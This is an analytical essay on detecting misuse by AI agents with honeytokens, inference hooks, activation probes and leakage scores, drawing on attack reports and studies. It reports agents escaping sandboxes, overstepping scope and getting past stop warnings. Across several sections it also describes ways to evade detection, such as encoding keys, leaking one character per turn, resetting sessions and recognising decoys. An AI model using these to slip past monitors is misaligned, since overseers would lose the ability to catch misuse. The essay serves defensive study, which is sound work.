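An attack that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 gives some idea of how short *T* can be. The disclosure concerned ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A GitHub user published ARTEX in July 2026, and criminals and state-backed groups soon adopted it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six such groups, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on telecommunications companies.

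ARTEX is fast because almost no step waits for a person. The operator sets a goal, and a planning agent breaks the work into short instructions. Worker agents carry these out with ordinary hacking tools and record their findings in a shared store. Every new finding prompts the planner to issue the next instruction, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*. When an attack succeeds, the framework immediately sends more agents to the next stage.

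Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the passwords that programs use to log in. In one case reported by Help Net Security, an AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked secret and logged in to Microsoft's identity service as the application it belonged to. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent began to take data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords.

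A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded without human help, with the right version and the same secrets.

These figures come from a single case. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five minutes are not an average of the incidents Microsoft analysed. It is also unclear whether this agent ran on ARTEX. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general and does not name the framework. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, since the speed is the same either way.

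Other attacks took longer. In one attack on Microsoft 365, Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, took just under three hours to get from first targeting to privileged access, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). It spent part of that time guessing passwords, which produced more than 151,000 failed logins, at a peak of 2,900 a minute. @IT describes an intrusion of under three hours in which the attackers added credentials to an application and gave it the Global Administrator role. After that, revoking the identity they had first used would not have removed them.

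### Where a decoy would have been in time

None of the accounts of the five-minute case mentions a decoy. If the victim had left a fake application secret in the same code as the real one, and the agent had tried the fake one first, *T* would have been less than five minutes, because the agent had already spent some of that time searching. An alert that took two minutes to arrive would have left a person less than three minutes to read it, understand it and act. An alert that took 30 minutes would have arrived at least 25 minutes after the theft began.

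A fake entry inside the vault would have left even less time. By then the agent was already reading data, and it might have read the real entries before the fake one. An automatic cut-off as fast as Ghifiardi's could have stopped the agent from reading further, though perhaps not from reading the first few entries.

If a fake secret fails and the agent takes 28 seconds to try something else, as it did when correcting a version number, the defender has about half a minute to respond. This is only a rough guide, since choosing another key is a different task, and an agent with a list of keys could try the next one at once. In either case, there is enough time for an automatic response but not for a person to act.

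The defender may also have nothing obvious to cut off, because an outside agent that has tried only a fake secret has not yet used a real identity that could be revoked. The defender can block the agent's network address, but Help Net Security quotes Microsoft as saying that attackers who use ARTEX do change their addresses. Revoking the real secrets stored near the decoy would be more useful, but this is practical only if the defender already knows which ones they are.

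These agents work fast, so they may touch a tripwire early, which helps the defender. GitGuardian tested a version of ARTEX that had no dedicated secret scanner on a simulated code repository containing nine planted credentials. The agent began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention them, and it found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test can't show how soon a touch would have followed.

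The UK's NCSC reached a similar view of agentic attack tools in November 2026. It said they "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find, but warned that later tools may be built for stealth. A stealthier attacker would probably touch fewer decoys. If it also had to slow down, the defender would have more time to respond after any touch.

Even a slow alert can be useful in an attack that takes three hours. If the intruder touches a decoy in the first hour, a 30-minute delay leaves at least an hour and a half to respond, provided someone is awake. If the touch comes in the last ten minutes, the alert arrives after the attack has ended. Alert latency also excludes the time the intruder was active before touching a decoy. Amazon's decoy sensors captured requests from ARTEX agents and helped the company disrupt a campaign that had begun about a month earlier, according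 to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

A defender can also try to lengthen *T*. According to @IT, Microsoft recommends measures including tarpits, systems that respond slowly on purpose, and "fake wins", false evidence of success that leads an agent to stop. Microsoft reportedly saw accurate detection and less attack traffic when defenders combined such measures with honeypots and honeytokens, but @IT gives no figures. Narrower permissions also help, because an intruder whose first stolen identity can't open the vault has to spend time finding another.

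### Waiting for a second model

A company can also have a second model review its agents' actions and report anything suspicious, as OpenAI has done with the coding agents it uses internally. In March 2026, this review could take up to 30 minutes after a session ended.

The 30 minutes are similar to the delay of Thinkst's slowest key alerts, but they are counted from the end of the session, whereas a tripwire's latency is counted from the touch. If an agent misuses a credential ten minutes into a two-hour session, the review may not report it until 2 hours 20 minutes after the misuse. A honeytoken with a 30-minute delay would have sent an alert while the agent was still working.

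The review can also catch misuse that touches no decoy, and the rest of the session may show why the agent did it. For an attack that reaches its data in five minutes, the review is a tool for investigation. A faster reviewing model would shorten the 30 minutes, but the review starts when the session ends, so it can't stop anything the agent does during the session.

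## Checking for decoy credentials inside the agent's own run

An ordinary honeytoken can alert a defender during the session, but only once someone tries the key at the service it appears to open. A defender who controls how the agent runs can also look for the honeytoken in the text the model reads and writes. This check can raise an alarm without waiting for a cloud log, even if no one tries the key.

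### A hook on the model's text

In each turn, a program called the harness sends text to a language model, and the model writes a reply. If the reply includes a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text it sends next. Producing a reply is called inference. An inference hook checks the model's input or output at this step and can stop the run.

*Containing AI agents with honeytokens*, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published on 3 December 2026, combines such hooks with honeytokens. Anthropic claims the combination can detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes, the isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Escapes are worth planning for because O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found, in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately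 weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases.

Suppose the coding agent's container has a fake AWS key in its credentials file. A deployment fails, and the agent asks the harness to print that file. The harness runs the command and puts the file's contents, including the fake key, into the model's next input. A hook checks the input against a list of the company's honeytokens, finds the key and stops the run before the model writes anything more, so Amazon never receives a request. This hook would remove the delay that Ghifiardi measured between an agent receiving a key and using it. It would also catch an agent that reads the key and never tries it.

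The extra sensitivity can cause false alarms. An agent searching a folder for a misspelt variable name may pull the credentials file into its input along with fifty others. A hook on the output fires only if the model writes the key itself, for instance in a login command or a public comment. An honest agent has fewer reasons to do that, although one that quotes an exposed key while reporting it would also set off the alarm. A company could record input matches and stop the run only on output matches.

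Servers usually send a reply piece by piece while the model is still writing it. A key spans several pieces, so the hook that checks output has to hold back enough text to recognise a whole key. Tool calls are easier to check because the harness can't run a command until the model has finished writing it.

Where the check runs also matters. A company can build it into the harness, but an agent that has escaped its sandbox may be able to alter it there. The harness may also be compromised from the start, since agents' add-on skills and tool servers install from the internet "with no signing and no scanning", according to *Honeypots for AI Agents*. A hook on the server that runs the model is much harder to reach. Even an escaped agent needs that server for each new decision, and the input it sends normally includes what it has just read, which the hook can check for decoy credentials.

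That protection covers only text that passes through the model. An agent can write a command that uploads the credentials file to a web address, and the contents go from disk to network without appearing in the model's input or output. The hook can check only the file name in that command, so the company would also need to put the file's path on the list. A script the agent has already started may also keep running after the hook stops the model.

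Encoding can also defeat the match, for example if the agent converts the file to Base64, which rewrites data using 64 common characters, before printing it. A defender can add encoded forms to the list. Base64 works on groups of three bytes, so a key has three possible encodings, depending on where in a group it starts. Hexadecimal and reversed versions add a few more entries. But no list covers every form, because a model can also spell a key out in words or release one character per message.

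The hook works only if it runs on the model the intruder is using. A thief who uses a stolen cloud token from another computer doesn't use the company's model, and an outside AI agent probably runs on a model that someone else serves. The hook is therefore useful mainly against the company's own agents, when they are hijacked or overstep their authority. To catch thieves and outside agents, the company still needs decoy credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them.

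### Fake keys in the input, real keys elsewhere

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, put the decoys in the model's input instead of leaving them in a file for the agent to find. Their workshop paper from the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes a research prototype with three parts: honeytokens detected by text matching, a detector that reads the model's internal state, and a running score of how much a conversation has leaked. They call the results preliminary and say the prototype is not ready for deployment.

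The prototype addresses agents that have credentials in the same input as web pages and emails, where hidden instructions can tell the agent to reveal those credentials. The attacker may request an exact copy of a key, an encoded version, or a little of it at a time over many turns. The attacker may know that honeytokens and monitors are in use, but not which strings are fake or what the monitors' thresholds are.

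Chauhan and Revankar keep the real credentials in a table that only the tool runtime, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, uses. The model's input contains honeytokens, which are decoy credentials in the same formats. The agent can still query a database because the runtime has the real password. If an injected instruction makes the agent print a database password, it prints a honeytoken, and a text match on the reply raises the alarm.

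This works only if nothing in the input shows which keys are genuine. Where a deployment does leave real credentials visible among the decoys, the chance of catching an attacker who picks one at random is

P(detection) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *m* is the number of real credentials in view, *k* is the number of honeytokens, and *β* is the share of leaked honeytokens that the text match misses. With two real keys, eight honeytokens and a 1% miss rate, the chance is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. With sixteen honeytokens it rises to 88%. One real credential among 19 decoys gives 95% before misses, the same as Juels and Rivest's system with its 20 passwords. If every real credential stays in the runtime, *m* is zero and only the miss rate matters.

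The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell the keys apart. If a nearby comment or setting connects one visible key to a working tool, the attacker can choose that key and avoid the decoys. Chauhan and Revankar treat this as a deployment error that their design doesn't cover. The error could be common in real companies, since configuration files exist to connect keys to tools.

To make the honeytokens look real, the prototype counts how often one character follows another in genuine credentials of each type, then generates new strings with similar patterns. Before generating them, it adds random noise to the counts so that no single real credential has much influence on the results. This technique, called differential privacy, protects the real keys but doesn't prove that the fakes are convincing. Chauhan and Revankar test that separately, including with a format check and a small neural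 network that classifies strings as real or fake. They tabulate how well the system detected leaked honeytokens, but not how the honeytokens did on these tests.

The text detector scores each output and counts any score above a threshold as a match. The prototype sets this threshold from harmless examples, using conformal calibration. For example, with 999 harmless outputs and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. A new harmless output then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, if it comes from the same mix of work as the examples. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent's work changes or an attacker deliberately produces unusual text.

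On a small set of scenarios, the detector had 100% precision and a 100% detection rate, with or without calibration, and it caught a single leaked honeytoken 99% of the time. Calibration removed the need to tune the threshold by hand, but detection had no room to improve. The scenarios were also much easier than the public attack collections used later.

### Reading the model before it replies

A text match can miss an encoded key because it checks only the finished reply. Chauhan and Revankar also try to detect the attack earlier, from the model's activations. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token, or piece of text, while generating a reply. A small classifier that takes activations as input is called a probe.

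The prototype reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, after both the credential and the request, and just before the model produces its first token. Reading them at the credential itself doesn't work, because in most language models the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the credential comes before the malicious instruction, its activations are identical whether or not the instruction follows.

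It then measures how far these activations are from normal. For each of the last layers, Chauhan and Revankar calculate

*D* = √ Σ (*zᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² / (*σᵢ*² + 0.001)

where *zᵢ* is the current value of one feature, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are its mean and standard deviation over 500 harmless prompts. The small constant prevents division by a number close to zero. Each term is roughly the squared number of standard deviations from the normal value, so *D* is large when many features are unusual at once. The formula ignores correlations between features, because 500 prompts are too few to estimate them reliably.

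Eight layers give eight distances, which a small neural network with 9,473 parameters uses to decide whether the prompt is an attack. The network is trained on labelled attacks and harmless prompts. If it flags an attack, the system can abort before the model writes anything, so it doesn't matter how the model would have encoded the key.

The team tested the probe on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an openly available model. They report an AUROC of 0.998, meaning a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. The best of the four text-based methods reached 0.90, and simple substring matching reached 0.73. The probe's false alarm rate was 1.5%, compared with 8% to 18% for the text-based methods. The probe's performance also remained stable on encodings absent from its training data, while the text-based methods got worse on several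 of them.

Chauhan and Revankar warn that such a high figure is plausible only in their controlled set-up, where they knew where the credentials were and chose the reading positions accordingly. They also call for independent replication. The probe may not be detecting access to credentials at all. Attack prompts may differ from harmless ones in tone and wording, and a probe could learn that difference instead. To check this, the team disabled the most heavily weighted layers and measured the change in credential output, but they don't report a figure for it.

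The probe is a behaviour monitor, whereas the honeytoken match is a tripwire. Like other behaviour monitors, the probe is less reliable when an agent's normal work changes.

### Adding up small leaks

An attacker who obtains one character of a key per turn can avoid both a text match and a monitor that judges each reply separately. The prototype's third part therefore keeps a running score for the whole conversation. After each reply, a trained network compares the reply with the real secret context and with 16 false ones, and estimates how likely it is that the reply came from the real one. If that probability is *p*, the score for the turn simplifies to

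score = log₂(17*p*)

If a reply reveals nothing, the network does no better than chance among 17 contexts, so *p* is 1/17 and the score is 0 bits. If *p* is one half, the score is about 3.1 bits. The maximum is log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. In the main test, the system had a budget of 10 bits per conversation. It is designed to remove suspicious parts of a reply once the total reaches 9 bits, and to block the reply at 10.

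Chauhan and Revankar describe the score as a warning signal, not an upper limit on the leak. Its bits don't measure how much of the key the attacker has. One character chosen at random from 64 carries 6 bits, which is more than the score can register for a whole turn. Because of this per-turn limit, the score needs at least three turns to reach the budget, so other parts of the system have to catch a key that leaks all at once.

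The test used 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak a little of a secret.

| Method | Conversations detected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Substring match | 0% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard, applied to each turn | 12% | 4% |
| Honeytoken match | 6% | 0% |
| Running score | 90% | 0% |

LlamaGuard is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The honeytoken match caught 3 of the 50 conversations, as expected when no single reply contains a whole honeytoken. The running score caught 45, with detection at turn 9, according to the paper. If the attempts were evenly spread, nearly three of the average six would have happened by then.

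In the five conversations that the running score missed, the leaks mostly came early and the conversation ended before the score reached the threshold. An attacker could exploit this by keeping sessions short, or by starting a new session whenever the score gets high, because the prototype doesn't carry the score over between sessions. A real deployment would have to store it for each user or source. A lower threshold would catch more short attacks but could also block more harmless replies.

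### The parts together

Chauhan and Revankar also ran the system on single-turn attacks from four public collections, leaving out the examples they used to train the probe. They measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, including legitimate requests to use tools. The delay in the table is the processing time each method adds, not the time between the agent touching a decoy credential and the alarm.

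| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Output sanitiser | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Honeytoken text match | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Honeytoken match and input filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The plain honeytoken match missed 70% of these attacks, although the calibrated detector had caught almost everything in the small scenario set. The match works only when the reply contains something close to a planted string, and some attacks in the public collections don't produce one. The probe also did worse, detecting 88% of attacks in the mixed collections at a false alarm rate of 1.5%, while its earlier scores imply at least 98% at the same rate. Both drops suggest that a company should test these methods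 on its own agent's work before relying on them.

The result without the probe is hard to explain. This version adds the calibrated detector and the running score to the honeytokens, and it caught 71% of attacks, compared with 30% for the plain match. With a budget of 10 bits, the running score can't block anything in a single turn. Either the budget was much lower here or the calibrated detector accounts for the improvement, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

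The full prototype raises an alarm if any of its parts does, so it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 19 false alarms for each real one. The honeytoken match raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but that sample is too small to rule out a true rate as high as about 0.3%. Because the match catches only 30% of attacks, that rate would mean roughly ten false alarms for each real one, again assuming one attack per 1,000 prompts.

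### Credentials inside tool calls

The prototype's largest gap is that it checks the agent's ordinary replies for decoy credentials but not the fields of its tool calls, which agents normally use to send data. These calls are usually structured into named fields, such as the address and message body of a web request. Chauhan and Revankar call this gap "a severe structural blind spot" because many real agents use credentials mainly in tool calls.

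If the hijacked agent in Valenzuela's contract example sent the credentials out through a tool call, the prototype would miss them, because its text match checks only the summary that the user receives, which would not contain them.

Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the honeytoken match and the leakage score to the text of each tool call before the runtime executes it. This is a small change for the honeytoken match, since the call is also text. An inference hook on the model's output could check tool calls in the same way, as long as it covers the part of the output that contains them.

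However, the change could cause new false alarms. An honest agent that finds a plausible database password in its input may include it in a database call because it believes the call needs one. The prototype's separation of real and fake keys prevents this only if the agent understands that the runtime supplies the password. A developer could explain this in the instructions, but an attacker who read them would learn that the visible keys were useless. The prototype's tests don't measure how often honest agents would make this mistake.

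### What each check needs

The checks differ in how much of the system the defender has to control.

| Check | Access it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Honeytoken match in the company's own software | The text going to and from the model | Encoded keys; an agent that alters the software |
| Honeytoken match in an inference hook on the server | The serving system and the list of honeytokens | Encoded keys; data that never passes through the model |
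| Activation probe | The model's internal activations | Needs calibration; untested on models other than the one it was trained on |
| Running leakage score | The text, the secret context and a trained scoring network | Short conversations and new sessions |

A company that rents a model from a provider can check the text in its own software. It can run a check on the provider's server only if the provider offers one, and it would then have to share its list of honeytokens, which could leak from there too. The company also can't run a probe, because providers of closed models don't normally expose activations, which is why Chauhan and Revankar left the probe out of their tests on closed models.

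A company that runs an open model on its own machines can use all four checks, but it also has to maintain them. If it changes models, it can keep the honeytoken list but would probably need new training data and a new threshold for the probe. Model changes can be routine, as with Anthropic's incident agent.

For most companies, the honeytoken match is the sensible place to start, because it works with any model and added 2 milliseconds in the prototype. Its detection rate is low enough to justify adding other checks, but a company that can't read activations has fewer to choose from. In the test above, adding an ordinary input filter raised detection from 30% to 82%, but the filter also flagged 15% of harmless prompts. At that rate, an agent that handles hundreds of prompts a day would set off dozens of false alarms, too many for an automatic cut-off.

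## How much misuse tripwires catch

The wide gap between Chauhan and Revankar's two honeytoken results is typical. Across all published tests of tripwires, detection rates range from zero to 100%. Much of that variation comes from whether the intruder gets near the decoy and touches it.

### Three chances in a row

For a single tripwire, misuse produces an alarm only if three things happen in order:

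detection rate = P(pass) × P(touch, given pass) × P(alarm, given touch)

For a tripwire to catch misuse, the intruder has to reach a point where they could touch the object, they have to touch it, and the alarm has to arrive. The chance of each step is calculated only from cases that passed the previous one, so multiplying the three gives the exact chance of a catch, even if the steps aren't independent.

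As an invented example, suppose intruders come across a fake key in 40% of misuse cases, they try it in 70% of those, and 95% of the resulting alarms arrive. The detection rate is then 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 26.6%. Out of 1,000 cases, the intruder never comes across the key in 600, finds it but doesn't try it in 120, tries it but the alarm doesn't arrive in 14, and sets off an alarm that arrives in 266.

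The detection rate can never be higher than the smallest of the three chances. In this example, perfect alert delivery would raise the rate only to 28%, and a decoy that nobody could resist would raise it to 38%. Moving the key so that 80% of misuse passes it would raise the rate to 53.2%. Placement is the weakest of the three, so improving it comes first.

Chauhan and Revankar's formula for decoys in a model's input is a special case. The decoys are already in the input, so an attacker looking for a credential always comes across them, and the first chance is 1. The chance that the attacker touches a decoy is the share of visible credentials that are fake, and the chance that a touch raises an alarm is the text match's hit rate.

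### Several tripwires

How much three tripwires like the fake key catch depends on whether they miss the same cases. If each catches 26.6% of cases independently of the others, all three miss about 39.5% (0.734³), so together they catch 60.5%. If whatever lets an intruder avoid one also lets them avoid the others, the three together catch only 26.6%, the same as one.

Real sets fall somewhere between, and the reason for the overlap matters. Suppose all three decoys are on one route that 40% of misuse takes, but the intruder decides independently whether to touch each one. The detection rate is then 38.5%, and adding more decoys on that route cannot raise it above 40%. If the decoys are instead on unrelated routes but share one alert channel that is down 5% of the time, the rate is 59.5%, almost as good as full independence. A defender with three decoys should worry more about a shared route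 than a shared alert channel, as long as the channel is fairly reliable.

The coding agent's five tripwires overlap in this way, because a thief who has only the cloud token would trigger neither the fake key nor the decoy server. Even if tripwires were fully independent, catching 95% of misuse would take ten that each catch 26.6%.

### How often AI attackers take the bait

The 70% chance of a touch is invented, but there is some evidence about the real figure. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, reports a test of 21 language models on 174 standard exercises. The exercises were based on what an attacker sees while scouting a target, such as file listings and web server replies. They contained harmless items, real weaknesses and decoys, and each model marked what it would attack. The models fell for the decoys 78.5% of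 the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study.

Recognising a decoy did little to stop models from attacking it. When a model wrote in its reasoning that something looked like a trap, it still attacked 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and took 68%. Across the 21 models, the correlation between recognising traps and avoiding them was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

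The models also took conspicuous fake credentials and keys 83% to 100% of the time, which supports GitGuardian's view that camouflage matters less than most people suppose. But the models were answering written questions, where marking a decoy had no consequences for them. An agent told to stay hidden during a live attack has a reason to avoid suspicious objects, so 78.5% may be too high for a careful attacker.

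The exercises also tested whether decoys draw attackers away from real weaknesses. Decoys reduced human testers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no significant effect on the models' attacks. An AI attacker tends to attack both the decoy and the real target, so a decoy can alert the defender without protecting the real target.

### Decoys beside a real weakness

A tripwire can't catch anyone who never reaches it, however tempting it is. In the first study of *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi put decoys beside a real weakness in a small web service and let an agent choose between them. The agent, built on a model with 9.7 billion parameters, had to export the service's invented records. This required a valid key, which a diagnostic page leaked.

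One decoy was a backup file containing a fake key. The other was an outdated internal interface, which the service listed in two files that visitors often read to find its pages. Using the fake key or making 12 requests for decoys would have ended the session. Ghifiardi ran one session without decoys, one with fixed decoys, and one in which the internal interface kept offering more pages to fetch.

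In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key, exported the records with six requests in about a minute, and never requested a decoy, so the detection rate was 0 out of 2. In the session without decoys, the agent found the real key but kept sending its export requests to the wrong address until its three minutes ran out.

The only failed attack came in the session with no defence, which shows how little one session per condition can prove. The two successful sessions may not be separate evidence, because they used exactly the same number of requests and tokens and apparently the same random seed. They do show that an agent can ignore every decoy when a real weakness gives it what it needs first.

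*AgentTrap* (2026) describes a larger test with a similar layout. Eight autonomous hacking agents attacked a web application that had a real database flaw at one address and a honeypot at another. The honeypot adapted its replies to each agent to keep it occupied. Attacks on the real target succeeded 95.8% of the time without the honeypot and 79.2% of the time with it. Most attacks still succeeded because the flaw stayed open. These figures measure prevention and not detection, since an agent could set off an alarm at the honeypot and then succeed against the real target.

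### Hardening with and without a decoy

In his second study, Ghifiardi closed the leak and put the decoy where the leak had been. Closing or removing weaknesses is called hardening. He compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each. The attacker was an agent built on a smaller model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

| Version | What the diagnostic page returned | Successful exports | Plausible true success rate | Attacker identified and cut off |
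|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 83.9% to 100% | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening alone | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.1% | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening plus decoy | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.1% | 19 of 20 |

The plausible rates are 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty from a sample of 20. Each trial had three sessions, one per version, with the same task and random seed. The order of the versions rotated. Every session started with a new target and new keys. The agent had 90 seconds and eight requests.

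Ghifiardi ran the sessions in matched sets, which allowed pair-by-pair comparison. In all 20 pairs, the agent succeeded against the baseline and failed against the version with hardening and a decoy. If the two versions were equally hard to attack, each pair with differing results would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 20 going the same way would be 2 × (½)²⁰, or about 1 in 500,000. Results did not differ in any pair between hardening alone and hardening plus a decoy.

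The study is informative because it includes a version with hardening alone. Without that version, the results would show exports falling from 20 to 0 after Ghifiardi installed a decoy, and a reader could easily credit the decoy. The middle row shows that removing the leak was enough. Ghifiardi recommends that every future comparison include a hardened version without decoys, which few earlier studies have. A vendor that compares a system with decoys only to an undefended one may be measuring the benefit of repairs made along with the decoys.

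Ghifiardi's study could not have shown that the decoy helped prevent exports, because hardening alone had already reduced them to zero. In a company with several weaknesses, some of them unknown, cutting off intruders as soon as they touch a decoy might prevent a later theft by another route, but the study didn't test this because its service had only one planted weakness.

The decoy did identify the client in 19 of 20 sessions, whereas hardening alone turned the agent away without identifying the client. A defender could also set an alarm on requests for the removed page, which would itself be a tripwire. The 95% detection rate breaks down into the three chances. All 20 agents passed the decoy, 19 used the fake key, and all 19 uses led to a cut-off.

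In the remaining session, the agent read the fake key but sent a different, invalid credential to the export page. It then kept requesting a page that didn't exist until its turns ran out. An alarm triggered by reading the key would have caught this session too, but it would also have gone off for honest visitors who happened to open the page containing the key.

With 20 sessions, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The instructions gave the locations of the diagnostic and export pages, so every agent was bound to pass the decoy, and the study can't show how many would have found it unaided. Both of Ghifiardi's models are also tiny by current standards. A stronger model might notice that the key was fake, or might find a second weakness in a more realistic target and never need the key.

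### Tracebit's 95.9%

The largest test with strong models comes from Tracebit, the decoy company. In June 2026 it set agents built on ten leading models to attack a live AWS account it had built for the test, and counted 951 attack runs. Tracebit is reporting on its own product, and it calls AI attackers an "existential threat" to a business like its own.

Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* and Smith's *New Features* (2026) both report a detection rate of 95.9% for decoys. In Tracebit's report, the AI agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights, and the decoys gave warning a median of 8 minutes before the attacker's first critical action. *New Features* adds that the median time to the first touch of a decoy was under two minutes.

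That rate covers only some of the 951 runs. Smith describes it as the share of agents that reached administrator rights and had touched a decoy before their first critical action, and Tracebit elsewhere gives it as 95.9% of "compromising runs". Neither description includes an agent that used its starting rights to copy some data and then stopped. Under the definition of detection rate used here, that agent belongs in the total because it misused its access.

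Leaving out such runs probably raises the figure, because an agent that takes over an account has explored a lot along the way. Suppose each step of an attack has a 5% chance of touching a decoy. A 10-step theft would then touch one 40% of the time, and a 60-step takeover would touch one 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the same decoys could similarly give an excellent rate for takeovers and a mediocre one for small thefts.

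Tracebit's median warning time of 8 minutes is a stronger result if it is counted from the alert's arrival rather than from the moment the decoy is touched. An alert that comes through a cloud log can take up to 30 minutes, so if the count starts at the touch, the delay could use up the whole lead. Either way, half the runs gave less than 8 minutes of warning.

Tracebit also told some agents that there might be decoys in the account, and the rate of full compromise fell from 20% to 3%. The detection rate doesn't capture this preventive effect. A defender could get some of it by letting intruders know that decoys exist. But a warned agent may also touch fewer decoys, so the drop in compromises doesn't show whether the remaining attackers became harder to catch.

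In Tracebit's July test with five models, every successful attack on an account with a decoy set off an alert, but there were at most two dozen such attacks. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) covers 152 runs, including baseline runs with no decoy. In the other runs, the decoy also contained text meant to make the model stop, so only about 15% of them completed any attack.

### Misuse within granted permissions

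In all of these tests, the attacker needs something it doesn't have. An agent that already has access to the data can misuse it without looking for a key. In joint tests by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes (Singapore AISI, 2026), three agents worked through scenarios modelled on real deployments, and none completed every scenario both correctly and safely. The agents often finished the task but read information they didn't need, or disclosed it to the wrong people.

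A fake customer record in a database helps only if honest work has no reason to read it. An agent whose job is to update every customer will read the fake record each time and set off a false alarm. If an agent instead looks up one real customer and emails the details to a stranger, no tripwire goes off, because it never reads the fake record. The same is true of an agent that mails out a real customer list.

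Misuse that stays within the agent's permissions and away from every decoy can greatly reduce the overall catch rate. If half of all misuse is of this kind, tripwires that catch 95% of the rest catch only 47.5% of the total. Adding decoys would hardly change that. Narrower permissions would either prevent this misuse or force the agent to look for access it lacks, which may lead it to a decoy. They also let a company use agents in more places. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only database access is suitable for far wider use than one that can change production data.

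### Routes without a tripwire

The intruder may also take a route where nobody has planted a decoy, as the agent did in Ghifiardi's first study. A decoy in the standard credentials file misses an agent that the company has told to read its credentials elsewhere. The essay *Honeypots for AI Agents* suggests using logs of what agents, including honest ones, try to access to find out where access boundaries should be. A defender could also use these logs to decide where to put the next decoy.

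Testers can easily overlook routes without decoys, because the people who planted the decoys often also choose the attacks. If a team stages ten thefts through a cloud account that it has filled with decoys, it may measure a catch rate near 100%, but it would measure zero for ten thefts through an email tool that has none. Neither rate is a useful estimate for the company unless the staged thefts resemble the ones it is likely to face.

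### Intruders that recognise decoys

An attacker can also recognise a decoy and leave it alone. How well agents do this depends heavily on their instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one hacking agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt contained clues for detecting them, and 19% without the clues. The paper also cites a system that lets attack agents skip machines they suspect are honeypots.

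These results are consistent with Horizon3.ai's finding that models recognise decoys and touch them anyway. A model may not avoid suspected decoys by default, but its operator can instruct it to. If the agent then avoided 97% of decoys, the chance of a touch in the earlier example would fall from 70% to 3%, and the detection rate from 26.6% to about 1%. This caution would also hinder the attacker, because the agent would probably skip some real systems that look suspicious.

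Tripwires may catch less misuse as models improve. Tracebit sells decoys, but its *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive. Models can also learn during an attack. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* describes a November 2026 test by the security lab Irregular, in which agents that received feedback from a simple tripwire got past it in 107 of 120 runs. A catch rate measured on an intruder's first encounter with a tripwire may therefore be too high for later encounters.

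### Whether "modest" is a fair word

An average of the published rates would be a poor basis for calling tripwires modest detectors, because each test in the table counted something different.

| Test | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi, first study | Sessions that touched a decoy beside a real leak | 0 of 2 |
| Chauhan and Revankar, plain match | Single-turn attacks that revealed a honeytoken | 30% |
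| Ghifiardi, second study | Sessions that used a fake key in place of the leak | 19 of 20 |
| Tracebit, June | Takeovers that touched a decoy before the first critical action | 95.9% |
| Thinkst, internal tests | Agents that set off a decoy, number of runs not given | 100% |

The rates were high when the attacker explored widely or had to pass the decoy, and zero when a real weakness offered a quicker route, though that sample was tiny. Of these results, perhaps only the 30% is modest. The word better fits a guess about a whole company, where some misuse passes a decoy and much of it doesn't. The invented rates of 26.6% for one tripwire and 60.5% for three would count as modest, and they are not unreasonable guesses. But no published test has measured a realistic mix of theft, hijacking and overstepping against one set of tripwires, so nobody yet knows whether the overall rate is modest or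 worse.

A high detection rate can also come from models that touch almost anything, and Ghifiardi saw a legitimate agent touch a tripwire too. A tripwire that every agent touches is useless because it catches all misuse but can't distinguish it from legitimate activity.

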